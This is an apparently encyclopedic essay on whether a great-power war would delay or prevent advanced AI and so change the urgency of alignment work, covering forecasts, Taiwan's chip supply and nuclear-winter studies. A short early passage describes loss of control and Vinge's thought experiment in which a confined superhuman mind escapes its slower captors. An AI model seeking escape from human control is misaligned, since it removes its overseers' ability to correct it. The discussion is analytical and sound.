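# Whether a great-power war would make AI alignment less urgent

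## The question and its background

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Much of it is meant for systems far more capable than present ones, and alignment researchers hope to have working methods before those systems exist. A war between great powers could wreck the factories that make AI chips, scatter researchers or, at worst, bring down the industrial society that supports both. If a war might stop or delay advanced AI, should fewer people work on alignment now?

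The question matters because people and money are scarce. Someone choosing a career or funding other people's work has to decide between alignment, preventing war and many other causes without knowing which danger will arrive first. Much of the disagreement comes from vague terms. "War" can mean a six-week blockade or the destruction of most cities in the northern hemisphere, and "delay" can mean two years or two centuries.

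### Advanced AI and the singularity

Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically and strategically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The world could have transformative AI for years without superintelligence, for example if cheap systems matched skilled workers and firms ran millions of copies. Forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive are called AI timelines. Many of them rely on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI. A war could easily disrupt the supply of compute, since so many of the best chips come from Taiwan.

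The singularity is an older idea that owes its present meaning to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) used the word for the moment when technology creates minds greater than human ones. He thought people could not foresee events beyond that moment because their existing models of the world would stop working. He saw four ways to get there: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three need better computer hardware.

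Vinge took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is the condition alignment researchers work on.

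Vinge also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In the abstract to the same essay, which also circulates as *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He did not treat this as certain. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) sketched several futures in which the singularity never comes, though he still called it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

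Predicting a singularity is a stronger claim than predicting transformative AI. A government could plan, at least roughly, for an economy in which machines do most of the work, but Vinge holds that nobody can plan for what follows a singularity. The argument about war and alignment rests only on the weaker premise that someone may build AI powerful enough for its goals to matter a great deal, whether or not Vinge is right.

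### Why misaligned AI might be an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Researchers who consider misaligned AI an existential risk argue that a capable system could end up with goals nobody intended, and that people might then be unable to correct it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a broad review of the research, calls a system misaligned when its aims "conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). Developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals in line by line, and training can produce behaviour that looks right in tests but goes wrong elsewhere.

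Vinge thought that keeping a dangerous system locked up and using only its answers would fail. In his thought experiment, you are shut in your house with a limited data link to your captors, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He thought you would surely find a way out within some years of your own time. He also thought that building in strict rules would not help much, because rules strict enough to work would make the system less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. The thought experiment shows that confinement is hard if the system wants to leave, but it doesn't show whether the system would want to.

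Researchers now usually call the failure loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition, which covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The paper adds that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive but be permanently marginalised in a world it no longer controls. That outcome would still meet the definition of existential catastrophe given above.

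Misalignment is only one way people could lose control. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell treats matching machine objectives to human values as the central challenge of advanced AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses his view and argues that enough disruption alone could cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gained control. Solving alignment would therefore not remove every danger from AI, and a war might worsen some of those that remain.

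Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. According to ASIS International, the 2026 safety report records that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to worry about. In February 2026, Computer Weekly summarised the report as judging that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, and that the evidence did not show when or how they might. Even so, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It cites a 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

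### Urgency and importance

Importance is how much a piece of work matters, while urgency is how much is lost by doing it later. People confuse the two in everyday speech, and often in the debate about war.

A task's urgency and importance can change independently. When a house has a leaking roof and a storm is due on Saturday, the repair is urgent. If the forecast changes and the storm is due next month instead, the repair matters as much as before but can wait. If the owner then moves a piano under the leak, the repair matters more but is no more urgent, since a repair next week would still be as good as one today. If the only roofer in town is about to retire, the repair becomes urgent again, even though the storm is still a month away.

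A great-power war could change how urgent alignment work is, how important it is, or both. A war that delayed transformative AI by ten years could make the work less urgent but no less important. It could also leave a more hostile world in which a misaligned system would do greater harm, making the work more important even if nobody needed to finish it soon. If the war deprived the field of its researchers and their records, whatever they could do beforehand would become more urgent. Alignment would lose all its importance only if the war permanently ended the prospect of advanced AI. The claim that war makes alignment "less pressing" may therefore mean any of several things, and an argument for one will not support the others.

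### Four kinds of war

A great-power war is direct fighting, nuclear or not, between leading military states such as the United States, China and Russia. Some writers use a wider definition. The entry *Great power conflict* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, covers any military confrontation between states able to project influence across the globe. A blockade in which great powers never fire on each other fits only the wider definition, but it is still relevant here because it could affect AI more than some shooting wars would.

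A blockade or short war over Taiwan is the case that would affect the AI industry most directly. The laboratories, universities and power grids of the United States and China could come through it largely undamaged while the supply of new chips dried up. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes pressure short of invasion from a shooting war. Such pressure could leave the chip factories standing and make access to them something to bargain over, while in a shooting war one side or the other would probably destroy much of the island's manufacturing.

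A conventional war lasting years would draw in whole economies. Its effect on AI would depend less on any single factory than on how governments used their scientists, electricity and remaining chips. They might put all of these resources into shells and ships, or a large share into military AI.

In a limited nuclear exchange, the combatants use a small number of weapons, perhaps against military targets, and then stop. Most of the world's industry and AI researchers would survive. But politics would change at once, and no one can say with confidence how governments would then treat a technology that might give them a military edge.

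A full nuclear exchange is one in which the great powers use a large part of their arsenals. *Great power conflict*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, puts the world total at around 10,000 warheads, many of them at least ten times as powerful as the bombs of the Second World War. It describes a war that could kill billions, partly through famine if smoke darkened the sky. After a war on this scale, the survivors might be unable to run an electricity grid, let alone make advanced chips.

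A forecast of nuclear war may include smaller wars than a reader would expect. 80,000 Hours cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "global thermonuclear war". The question covers any war in which two countries each detonate at least 50 warheads outside their own territory, or three countries at least 10 each, with a minimum yield of 10 kilotons. A war could meet that test with 30 warheads, well under one per cent of the world's stock. Using the probability of such a war to predict the end of AI development therefore also requires an estimate of how likely the war would be to cause the collapse of industrial society.

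One kind of war can also turn into another, as a fight over Taiwan could become a long war and then a nuclear one. Wars also differ in whether AI helps cause them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasts for assuming that any conflict with China would be largely about AI, when one could easily break out for older reasons. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers how AI could lead to war. It argues that if AI begins to automate research, military technology may change so fast that the arrangements that keep the peace break down. A war that starts because one side is close to superintelligence comes late in AI development, when a delay would have quite different effects than it would have had ten years earlier.

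### Four effects on AI

Prevention means that nobody ever builds transformative AI, while delay means that somebody builds it later. To prevent it, a war would have to end human civilisation permanently, or leave behind a political order that banned the technology and never lost the power to enforce the ban. People living through thirty years without progress could not tell whether the technology had been prevented or delayed, because that depends on whether anyone builds it afterwards.

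Forecasters sometimes use "derailment" for both delay and permanent prevention, meaning that an outside event, such as a war, pushes transformative AI past a stated date. The term suits a forecast with a deadline. If the question is whether transformative AI will exist by 2045, the answer is no whether a war delays it until 2047 or rules it out forever. But the difference between those outcomes matters greatly to someone deciding whether to work on alignment.

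War might also cause acceleration, bringing transformative AI sooner than peace would have, if frightened governments spent on it as they once spent on the atomic bomb. And it might worsen the conditions of development, with secret projects, little safety research and no exchange of warnings between rivals. Worse conditions can accompany either acceleration or delay. For example, a country could lose most of its chips, fall five years behind schedule and then build its systems in secret with nobody checking the work.

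Overhang also complicates any delay. Researchers use the term for unused capacity, such as stockpiled chips or untried algorithms, that allows a sudden jump in progress once an obstacle is removed. If theorists kept publishing through a ten-year chip shortage, the first large computers built afterwards could use ten years of new ideas at once. Progress would be slow during the shortage and unusually fast after it, so the total delay would be shorter than the shortage.

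### Three positions and what divides them

Three answers to the opening question recur.

- A great-power war could destroy the chip supply, the research base or the industrial society on which advanced AI depends, so that transformative AI comes very late or never. Alignment is therefore less pressing than it looks, and some of the people who work on it would do more good elsewhere, perhaps in preventing the war.
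- A war would interrupt AI development, but survivors would rebuild and would sooner or later face the same unsolved problem. Alignment keeps its importance, and a delay is at most a reason to change the timing of the work.
- War, or the mere fear of it, would lead states to build AI in haste and in secret, with less care for safety. Alignment becomes more urgent as the chance of war rises, even if the war never comes.

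Each of these answers fits some kinds of war better than others, so they conflict less than they appear to. A person could accept the first for a full nuclear exchange, the second for a long conventional war and the third for the years of tension before either. Under the third, war is also a risk factor, meaning it raises existential risk by making other dangers more likely or harder to handle. 80,000 Hours applies this idea to international tension itself, which can do harm without any fighting. The Cold War powers never fought each other directly, but they built tens of thousands of warheads, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them.

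Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as whether war or transformative AI is likely to come first. Forecasters express these chances as a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. At a constant hazard rate of one per cent a year, used here only as an illustration, the chance of at least one war in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. People also disagree about how much each kind of war would slow AI, and about whether anyone would use the extra time well. For example, a decade without new chips would not improve safety if alignment researchers spent it in military service.

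Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose everyone agreed that a war would delay transformative AI by seventy years and change nothing else about it. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could treat the delay as close to prevention, since most of them would be dead before the danger returned. Someone who gives equal weight to later generations would think the delay removes almost none of the danger, because it only changes who is at risk. They would also distinguish a war that killed many people from one that prevented AI by ending civilisation. They would consider the second an existential catastrophe in itself, and avoiding misaligned AI would not make up for it.

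## The case that a great-power war would prevent or long delay advanced AI

In a 2007 talk on futures without a singularity, Vinge discussed war at length, but he attributed the singularity's absence to bad software. He called the condition behind all these futures the "Age of Failed Dreams". In it, programmers never learn to use faster hardware properly, and their biggest projects fail so badly that the owners abandon them. Some automated systems fail catastrophically. For example, human air traffic controllers occasionally cause a collision, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Buyers then see little reason to pay for better chips, so manufacturers improve them more slowly, even though they have not reached any physical limit. Materials research also stagnates, and human-level AI never arrives.

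In one of Vinge's scenarios, war destroys a civilisation that has already missed the singularity. He named it "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that each side deters attack by being able to destroy the other. Environmental stress, which a singularity might have relieved, pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, the confrontation ends on one "bad afternoon", after which humanity falls back to the Stone Age and gradually dwindles to extinction.

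The talk therefore gives only indirect support to the idea that war would stop AI. If a war could return people to the Stone Age after AI had failed, it could presumably do the same while AI was still advancing. But Vinge didn't assign probabilities to his scenarios. He was sceptical of some well-known claims about nuclear winter, though he thought the effects of a maximum nuclear exchange were very uncertain. He also described a scenario in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, which he found more plausible than a peaceful golden age.

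Vinge (2013), in *MADness*, came closer to the argument that people now make about war and AI. The website Edge had asked contributors what people should worry about, and he answered that most dangers are either likely but survivable, or deadly but very improbable. He thought war between great nations, especially under mutually assured destruction (MAD), was both likely within a few decades and able to destroy civilisation. He ranked it first by likelihood multiplied by destructiveness, for as long as people have no defence against their weapons and nowhere to live beyond their reach.

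He thought the United States and the Soviet Union had survived more by luck than by wisdom, though he acknowledged that such a war benefits nobody and that both countries sincerely tried to avoid it. He considered one century too small a sample to be reassuring. Traditional political quarrels could still start a war, and automated weapons could escalate it faster than anyone could think. He also pointed out that terrorists and vandals are few, while planning for mutually assured destruction employs hundreds of thousands of a society's most capable people in preparing a war nobody could survive.

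He concluded that if humanity avoids blowing itself up, it will have time to create things whose benefits are beyond imagination. This places war before the advanced technology, as the argument that war would prevent advanced AI requires. But he gave no figures for likelihood or destructiveness, and he did not include misaligned AI among the dangers he compared.

### Putting a number on derailment

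Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did give figures in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which they wrote for an essay contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders had studied semiconductor physics and advised chip companies before becoming a research engineer at OpenAI.

The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The paper interprets this to mean that such systems must also be in use at scale by 2043. An AI that did three-quarters of all valuable work might be transformative in the usual sense and still not meet this standard.

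They split the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They then did the same for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | not applicable |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
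| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All steps together | 0.4% | 41% |

The result for 2043 is low mainly because of the first five steps, which concern software, hardware and production, and whose probabilities multiply to about 1 per cent. If war had no chance of derailing AI, the total would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent. A reader can therefore reject the overall result and still take the estimate for war seriously.

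That estimate is the product of two probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40 per cent chance of severe war by 2042, assuming a world on course for transformative AGI, and a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay AGI past that date. Together these give a 30 per cent chance of derailment (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30). The remaining quarter of wars would be too limited to cause that delay, or would start when AGI was nearly finished.

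Neither author is an expert on war, so they relied on other people's forecasts. For Taiwan, they gave particular weight to six superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, who in 2021 estimated a 14 per cent chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the annual risk stays constant, the chance over fifteen years is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36 per cent. This is a generous estimate of the chance of a severe war, because a conflict that killed 100 people might not close any chip factories. For a global war, they cited forecasts of 20 to 45 per cent.

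They were inclined to go lower, to about 30 per cent for Taiwan and 10 per cent for a global war. They then went up to 40 per cent overall, a figure they called a subjective judgement, because they expected progress in AI to make war more likely. If Russia's leaders saw the United States about to automate its economy, they might fear for their exports and military position and think they had little time to act.

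Most of the 40 per cent came from Taiwan. The separate estimate for nuclear war between great powers was a 10 per cent chance of war and, if it happened, a 70 per cent chance that it would be severe enough to delay transformative AGI past 2043, or 7 per cent in all. The 30 per cent figure therefore mainly reflects a shortage of chips, and only secondarily the ruin of industrial society.

### How war could cut off the supply of chips

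The most convincing part of the paper is its account of how many things could go wrong. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $200 million and takes 40 freight containers to ship, and ASML had made only about 150 of them by late 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, made 100 per cent of advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. They named many ways in which a war could stop or divert production:

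- Fighting could destroy chip factories, data centres, power stations or the plants of specialist suppliers, some of which have no substitute anywhere.
- Taiwan's government, TSMC's own employees, the United States or China could sabotage the factories to keep them out of an opponent's hands.
- The factories could survive but stop running because skilled staff refused to work, neon gas and spare parts no longer arrived, or someone remotely disabled the software in the machines.
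- China could keep the factories open and send their output to Chinese buyers.
- Governments could divert chips to the war effort and draft engineers, while the next generation missed its education.
- Investors could stop paying for new factories because demand had collapsed, because China was taking the profits to offset sanctions, or simply because they feared a war that never came.

Even if China took Taiwan quickly and without bloodshed, and other countries responded only by halting trade, the chip supply would suffer great damage. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, has said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. China could eventually rebuild the supply chain, but it would take years, and sanctions might keep the chips from developers in other countries.

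Other factories could not take over immediately. The paper forecasts that production would move to Samsung, Intel, and TSMC's factories outside Taiwan, such as those in Arizona. But these factories would have no free capacity, and engineers would need time to adapt each chip design to a different manufacturing process. AI companies would also have to outbid Apple and other rich customers for the remaining capacity.

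A wider war could also kill or displace many of the people who develop AI. Much of the world's AI expertise was in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. On this view, progress could be set back by years if thousands of experts there were killed, drafted or evacuated. If an enemy had targeted them deliberately, some survivors might not want to continue their work.

A war could cut the factories' output in many ways, so protecting them from bombs would not be enough to maintain it. But nearly all of these would cause a shortage lasting years, which people could end by rebuilding.

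### Delay past a deadline

The 30 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years before that deadline. A war that delayed it by only three years could therefore easily count as a derailment.

With a deadline of 2100, their estimate of the chance that war derails transformative AGI falls to 10 per cent, even though war has 57 more years in which to break out. They reasoned that a war could halt AI for decades and still leave time to build it, so war would prevent transformative AGI by 2100 only if it left people permanently unable to build it or no longer interested in doing so. They thought war quite likely to delay AI but unlikely to prevent it for the rest of the century.

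The paper is also a forecast from 2023, and AI has since advanced faster than some of its assumptions allowed. It noted that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been growing by about 50 per cent a year, and considered it aggressive to assume that this growth would continue until 2042, when revenue would reach $36 trillion. To reach that figure at the same rate, revenue would need to be about $37 billion in the whole of 2025. Nvidia reported about $51 billion in data-centre revenue for the single quarter that ended in October 2025. Higher prices may explain some of the difference, but developers clearly have far more computing power than the paper's projection implied.

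They also doubted that AI short of transformative AGI would speed up AI development much. The AI company Anthropic has since said that its Claude models write most of its new code. This is Anthropic's own account, and a company can produce more code without making faster scientific progress. Still, it is harder now than in 2023 to assume that human researchers will do nearly all the work until transformative AGI is built.

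Both developments weaken the assumption that transformative AGI would arrive only just before 2043. They also affect how much delay a war could cause, because in the paper's forecast an invasion of Taiwan would cause delay only if it came before developers had enough hardware. Neither development has made the supply chain less fragile for those who still need new chips.

An event can derail AI only if it happens well before AI is finished, so the paper tells readers who expect transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years that "you may want to substantially reduce our forecasts of derailment". If the risk is constant, a 40 per cent chance of war over twenty years works out to about 2.5 per cent a year, or about 16 per cent over seven years. The reduction would be smaller if the paper is right that AI progress makes war more likely, because the most dangerous years would then come just before transformative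 AGI, however soon that is.

### The dispute over multiplying the steps

Multiplying ten probabilities is legitimate only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had followed this rule, but critics of their paper thought they had applied it inconsistently.

Taiwan is the clearest example. The step about war follows one in which the world has massively increased chip production, and the critics argued that Taiwan would probably matter far less in such a world. A 30 per cent chance of derailment might be reasonable for an industry concentrated on one island, but not for one that had already expanded that much. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might rely too much on the state of production at the time.

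But in another exchange, Sanders said that by 2035 Nvidia might already dominate production at Samsung as well as at TSMC, in which case it could not move its orders to Samsung if TSMC closed. Building factories elsewhere reduces the share of output that a war over Taiwan would remove, but it provides spare capacity only if somebody deliberately keeps some idle.

Critics also objected to the order of events. If the technical steps succeed only just before 2043, a war would have hardly any time to interrupt them. Sanders answered that the war could come earlier, even in 2028, because the step is the probability that war stops the world from reaching transformative AGI in time when it otherwise would have. That makes the calculation coherent, but it creates a difficulty for the 40 per cent, because the paper raised its estimate of the chance of war partly on the basis of how rivals would react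 once AGI existed. That reason cannot apply to a war in 2028 unless AGI arrives very early. Sanders did expect an expensive form of AGI to exist for some time before the cheap, widespread kind, which would leave a few dangerous years in between.

Another criticism was that the ten steps include five kinds of event that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up. One critic added three that could: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that increases investment in the field. If each has a 5 per cent chance of putting AGI back on schedule when it would otherwise be late, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. The chance of transformative AGI by 2043 then rises from 0.4 per cent to about 14 per cent. The 5 per cent figures are guesses, and it takes a much larger push to bring AGI back on schedule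 when it is decades late than to delay it when it is barely on time. Even so, Sanders agreed that it was reasonable to include such events and that they would raise the total considerably. War could slow AI down by wrecking factories, but it could also speed it up by starting a race.

These objections weaken the 0.4 per cent estimate much more than the 30 per cent estimate for war. The war estimate depends on only two numbers, and a reader who thinks Taiwan will matter less can lower either one without changing the other nine steps.

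### Three conclusions people draw

Alignment would be moot, as some people conclude, only if a war were almost certain to come before transformative AI and almost certain to prevent it permanently. Let p be the chance that a war comes first and q the chance that such a war rules out transformative AI for good. If war changes nothing else, alignment keeps a fraction 1 − pq of the importance it would have without war. With the paper's 40 per cent for p and an invented 10 per cent for q, the fraction is 0.96. Even if q were 50 per cent, it would be 0.8.

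None of the writers above defends numbers that would make alignment moot. The nuclear war in Vinge's talk ends in extinction, but the same summary reports that he considered repeated collapse and recovery the most probable of his scenarios. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that AGI was likely to come eventually, that it might threaten humanity's existence, and that people should worry about it today.

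A more modest conclusion is that alignment can wait. A delay of ten or twenty years would be enough, even if civilisation survived the war. But alignment work must be worth as much later as it is now, and there must still be people able to do it after the war. The delay must also be likely enough to justify the risk of waiting, because researchers have to choose before they know whether the war will happen. On the paper's figures, there is a 70 per cent chance that war does not push transformative AGI past 2042. In that case, anyone who had put off the work in the hope of a delay would have lost those years. Waiting makes much more sense after a war has closed the factories than while war is only a possibility.

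Other people conclude that war is the nearer danger and should come first. Their argument works whether or not war would affect AI, but it requires that war be the greater danger over the next few decades and that extra work on preventing it reduce that danger by more than the same work would reduce the danger from AI. Vinge's 2013 ranking supports only the claim about the size of the danger. He suggested resisting the argument that MAD is safe and studying how unintended wars began, especially the First World War, including whether small allies could draw in large powers. But he did not estimate how much this would help. Someone who thinks war is more dangerous than AI might still choose to work on alignment if a few more researchers could make a real difference there and a few more opponents of nuclear war could not.

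## The case that war only postpones the problem

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a war much more likely to delay AI than to prevent it for the rest of the century. If they are right, people would still have to deal with advanced AI once the delay was over. The argument that the problem would come back has four steps:

1. Few wars, even nuclear ones, would kill everyone.
2. The survivors would probably rebuild an industrial society.
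3. That society would have the same reasons to build advanced AI as today's does.
4. Its engineers would then face the alignment problem again.

The chance that a war rules out transformative AI for good is one minus the product of the chances of the first three steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that some people survive is 99 per cent, the chance that they rebuild is 90 per cent and the chance that they then build transformative AI is 95 per cent. The chance that the war rules it out would then be 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 15 per cent.

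The fourth step needs little defence, because nobody would learn from a war how to give a capable machine the right goals. If industrial society survived the war, there would be little doubt about the first two steps either. The argument is therefore hardest to defend in the case of a full nuclear exchange.

### Why survivors would build AI again

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "technological completion conjecture" that supports the third step. According to the conjecture, unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if the laws of physics and the available materials allow it.

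Bostrom argues that funding and short-term choices affect when people gain a capability, but not whether they do. If nobody works on a technology directly, someone may reach the same capability by another route, or instruments and general understanding may improve until a tiny effort is enough. On this view, a war that closed every AI laboratory would only delay advanced AI, provided that people somewhere went on doing science.

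The conjecture includes no dates, so it would still be true if AI took another 10,000 years. Bostrom asked people who doubt that a technology will ever arrive to consider whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will come soon. He also pointed out that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

He acknowledged that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people never master it. This objection is weak for AI close to today's, since engineers have already built today's systems, but it could still apply to superintelligence. People might also be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. A lasting ban on AI would be an example, and a war could conceivably lead to one.

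Vinge argued in 1993 that such a ban would fail even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. He reasoned that each advance in automation gives such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This argument assumes that rivals could build the forbidden technology, but a war might leave no such rivals. If only one country still had modern industry, its government would have no competitor to fear. If a single rebuilt factory made all the world's advanced chips, inspectors could keep track of the buyers. But to prevent AI permanently, a ban would have to hold in every later generation, even as other countries recovered and built their own factories. If a ban had a one per cent chance of failing each year, it would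 have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than a one per cent chance of lasting five centuries.

Vinge was probably too confident that nobody could stop AI even temporarily, but an agreement still seems unlikely to prevent it permanently. The other way a war could prevent AI is by ending research altogether. Whether it would do so depends on how many people survive and what they can rebuild.

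### How many people a nuclear war would leave

After a full nuclear exchange, famine might kill many more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the air, and sunlight would heat the soot and lift it into the stratosphere. No rain would wash it out at that height, so it would block sunlight for years. In the resulting nuclear winter, temperatures would start to fall within weeks and reach their lowest point two or three years after the war.

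Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They used climate models to work out how much different amounts of soot would cool the Earth, and crop and fishery models to work out how much food would remain. The table gives their six scenarios. The first five are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked.

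| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons and yield | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

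In the largest war, crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years, and in most countries fewer than a quarter of the people would be alive after two years. Australia would do much better, mainly because its wheat would still grow, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. The team used 2010 populations, which came to 6.7 billion people in the countries they studied. Subtracting deaths from the attacks and from starvation leaves about a billion.

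These figures assume that international food trade stops completely and that people adapt only a little, for example by eating half of the grain they would have fed to animals. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review for a United Nations panel, Jehn (2026) contrasts them with later work by Rivers and colleagues. Rivers and colleagues modelled continued trade and rapid adaptation, and found that people could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. Farmers could move crops to warmer regions, and factories could grow edible protein in tanks.

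Jehn thinks the main obstacle is cooperation, because nothing in physics or current technology would stop people from growing enough food. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has produced some of the research on adaptation, helped him with the review. But Jehn also lists losses beyond the effect of the cold on crops. Shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could cut production by up to 70 per cent, and deeper frost could disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

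The dispute over soot is more basic. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, contrasts Xia's figures with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Reisner's group is at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Jehn notes that outside researchers cannot easily get the group's data and code, so they cannot repeat the calculations. He adds that critics accuse the group around the climate scientist Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, of overly pessimistic assumptions. Estimates of how much of a modern city would burn vary so widely that nuclear winter would be impossible under some and certain under others.

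Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists have mostly divided by employer since the 1980s over whether nuclear war would cause severe cooling. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect it, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories have an institutional interest in doubting it, since a country has less reason to plan a nuclear attack if even a successful one would leave it starving. He doesn't consider the university scientists politically neutral either. Such motives may explain why people doubt a result, but they aren't evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce.

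The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the most thorough recent assessment, leaves the question open. Congress asked for the report, and a committee reviewed existing research for it but ran no models of its own. The report found uncertainty at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on society, and this uncertainty accumulates. It did not cover radioactive fallout, which was outside its task. According to Ross, the studies largely agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet, but disagree on whether fires would lift that much so high. The United Nations panel should publish its own study in 2027.

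The National Academies committee also thought that countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. Its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia's largest case. Five billion deaths is therefore better read as a bad case than as the expected result of a great-power nuclear war.

For the future of AI, the number of survivors matters more than the number of deaths. Even Xia's worst scenario leaves about one billion people alive, which was the world's population in 1835 by Bostrom's account. The industrial revolution was already well under way by then, so a population of that size would not in itself rule out modern industry.

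Extinction is much harder to cause than the death of most people. Ladish (2023), in *Nuclear War Is Unlikely To Cause Human Extinction*, put the probability of extinction below one per cent even if the great powers used their complete arsenals. He thought neither the explosions nor radiation could kill everyone, which left nuclear winter as the most plausible cause. He argued that some populations would survive even the most severe winter, partly because humans cope with changes in temperature better than most mammals do. He also thought Robock's model probably overestimates the cooling, and that military planners know about the danger and can choose their targets accordingly. The point about planners is the least reassuring because it depends on them acting on what they know.

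Ladish's estimate applies to the weapons that exist now. A commenter on the forum version of his essay, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, agreed with the estimate but warned that a new arms race could make the risk much higher. The world once had over 70,000 nuclear weapons, and had about 14,000 when the comment appeared. The United States was then spending about a thirtieth of its economic output on its armed forces, down from about a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s, so it could afford many more weapons.

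### What they would have to rebuild

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone else studying what would happen after a collapse, according to 80,000 Hours' interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. In her most extreme case, a catastrophe kills 99.99 per cent of people, wrecks much of the infrastructure and temporarily changes the climate. She still thought it fairly unlikely that the remaining 800,000 would die out as a direct result. She expected hundreds of thousands to live on leftover food until they worked out how to farm and fish.

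Survival does not guarantee progress, however. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, asked whether survivors could repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She considered their natural resources, surviving equipment, knowledge, population and institutions, as well as the demonstration effect, which is the advantage of knowing that something can be done because it has been done before. She concluded that they could industrialise again, but perhaps much more slowly than the first time, because they would have less access to resources and would have to relearn essential skills. The article is now labelled "outdated research", so it is more useful as a list of important factors than as a settled forecast.

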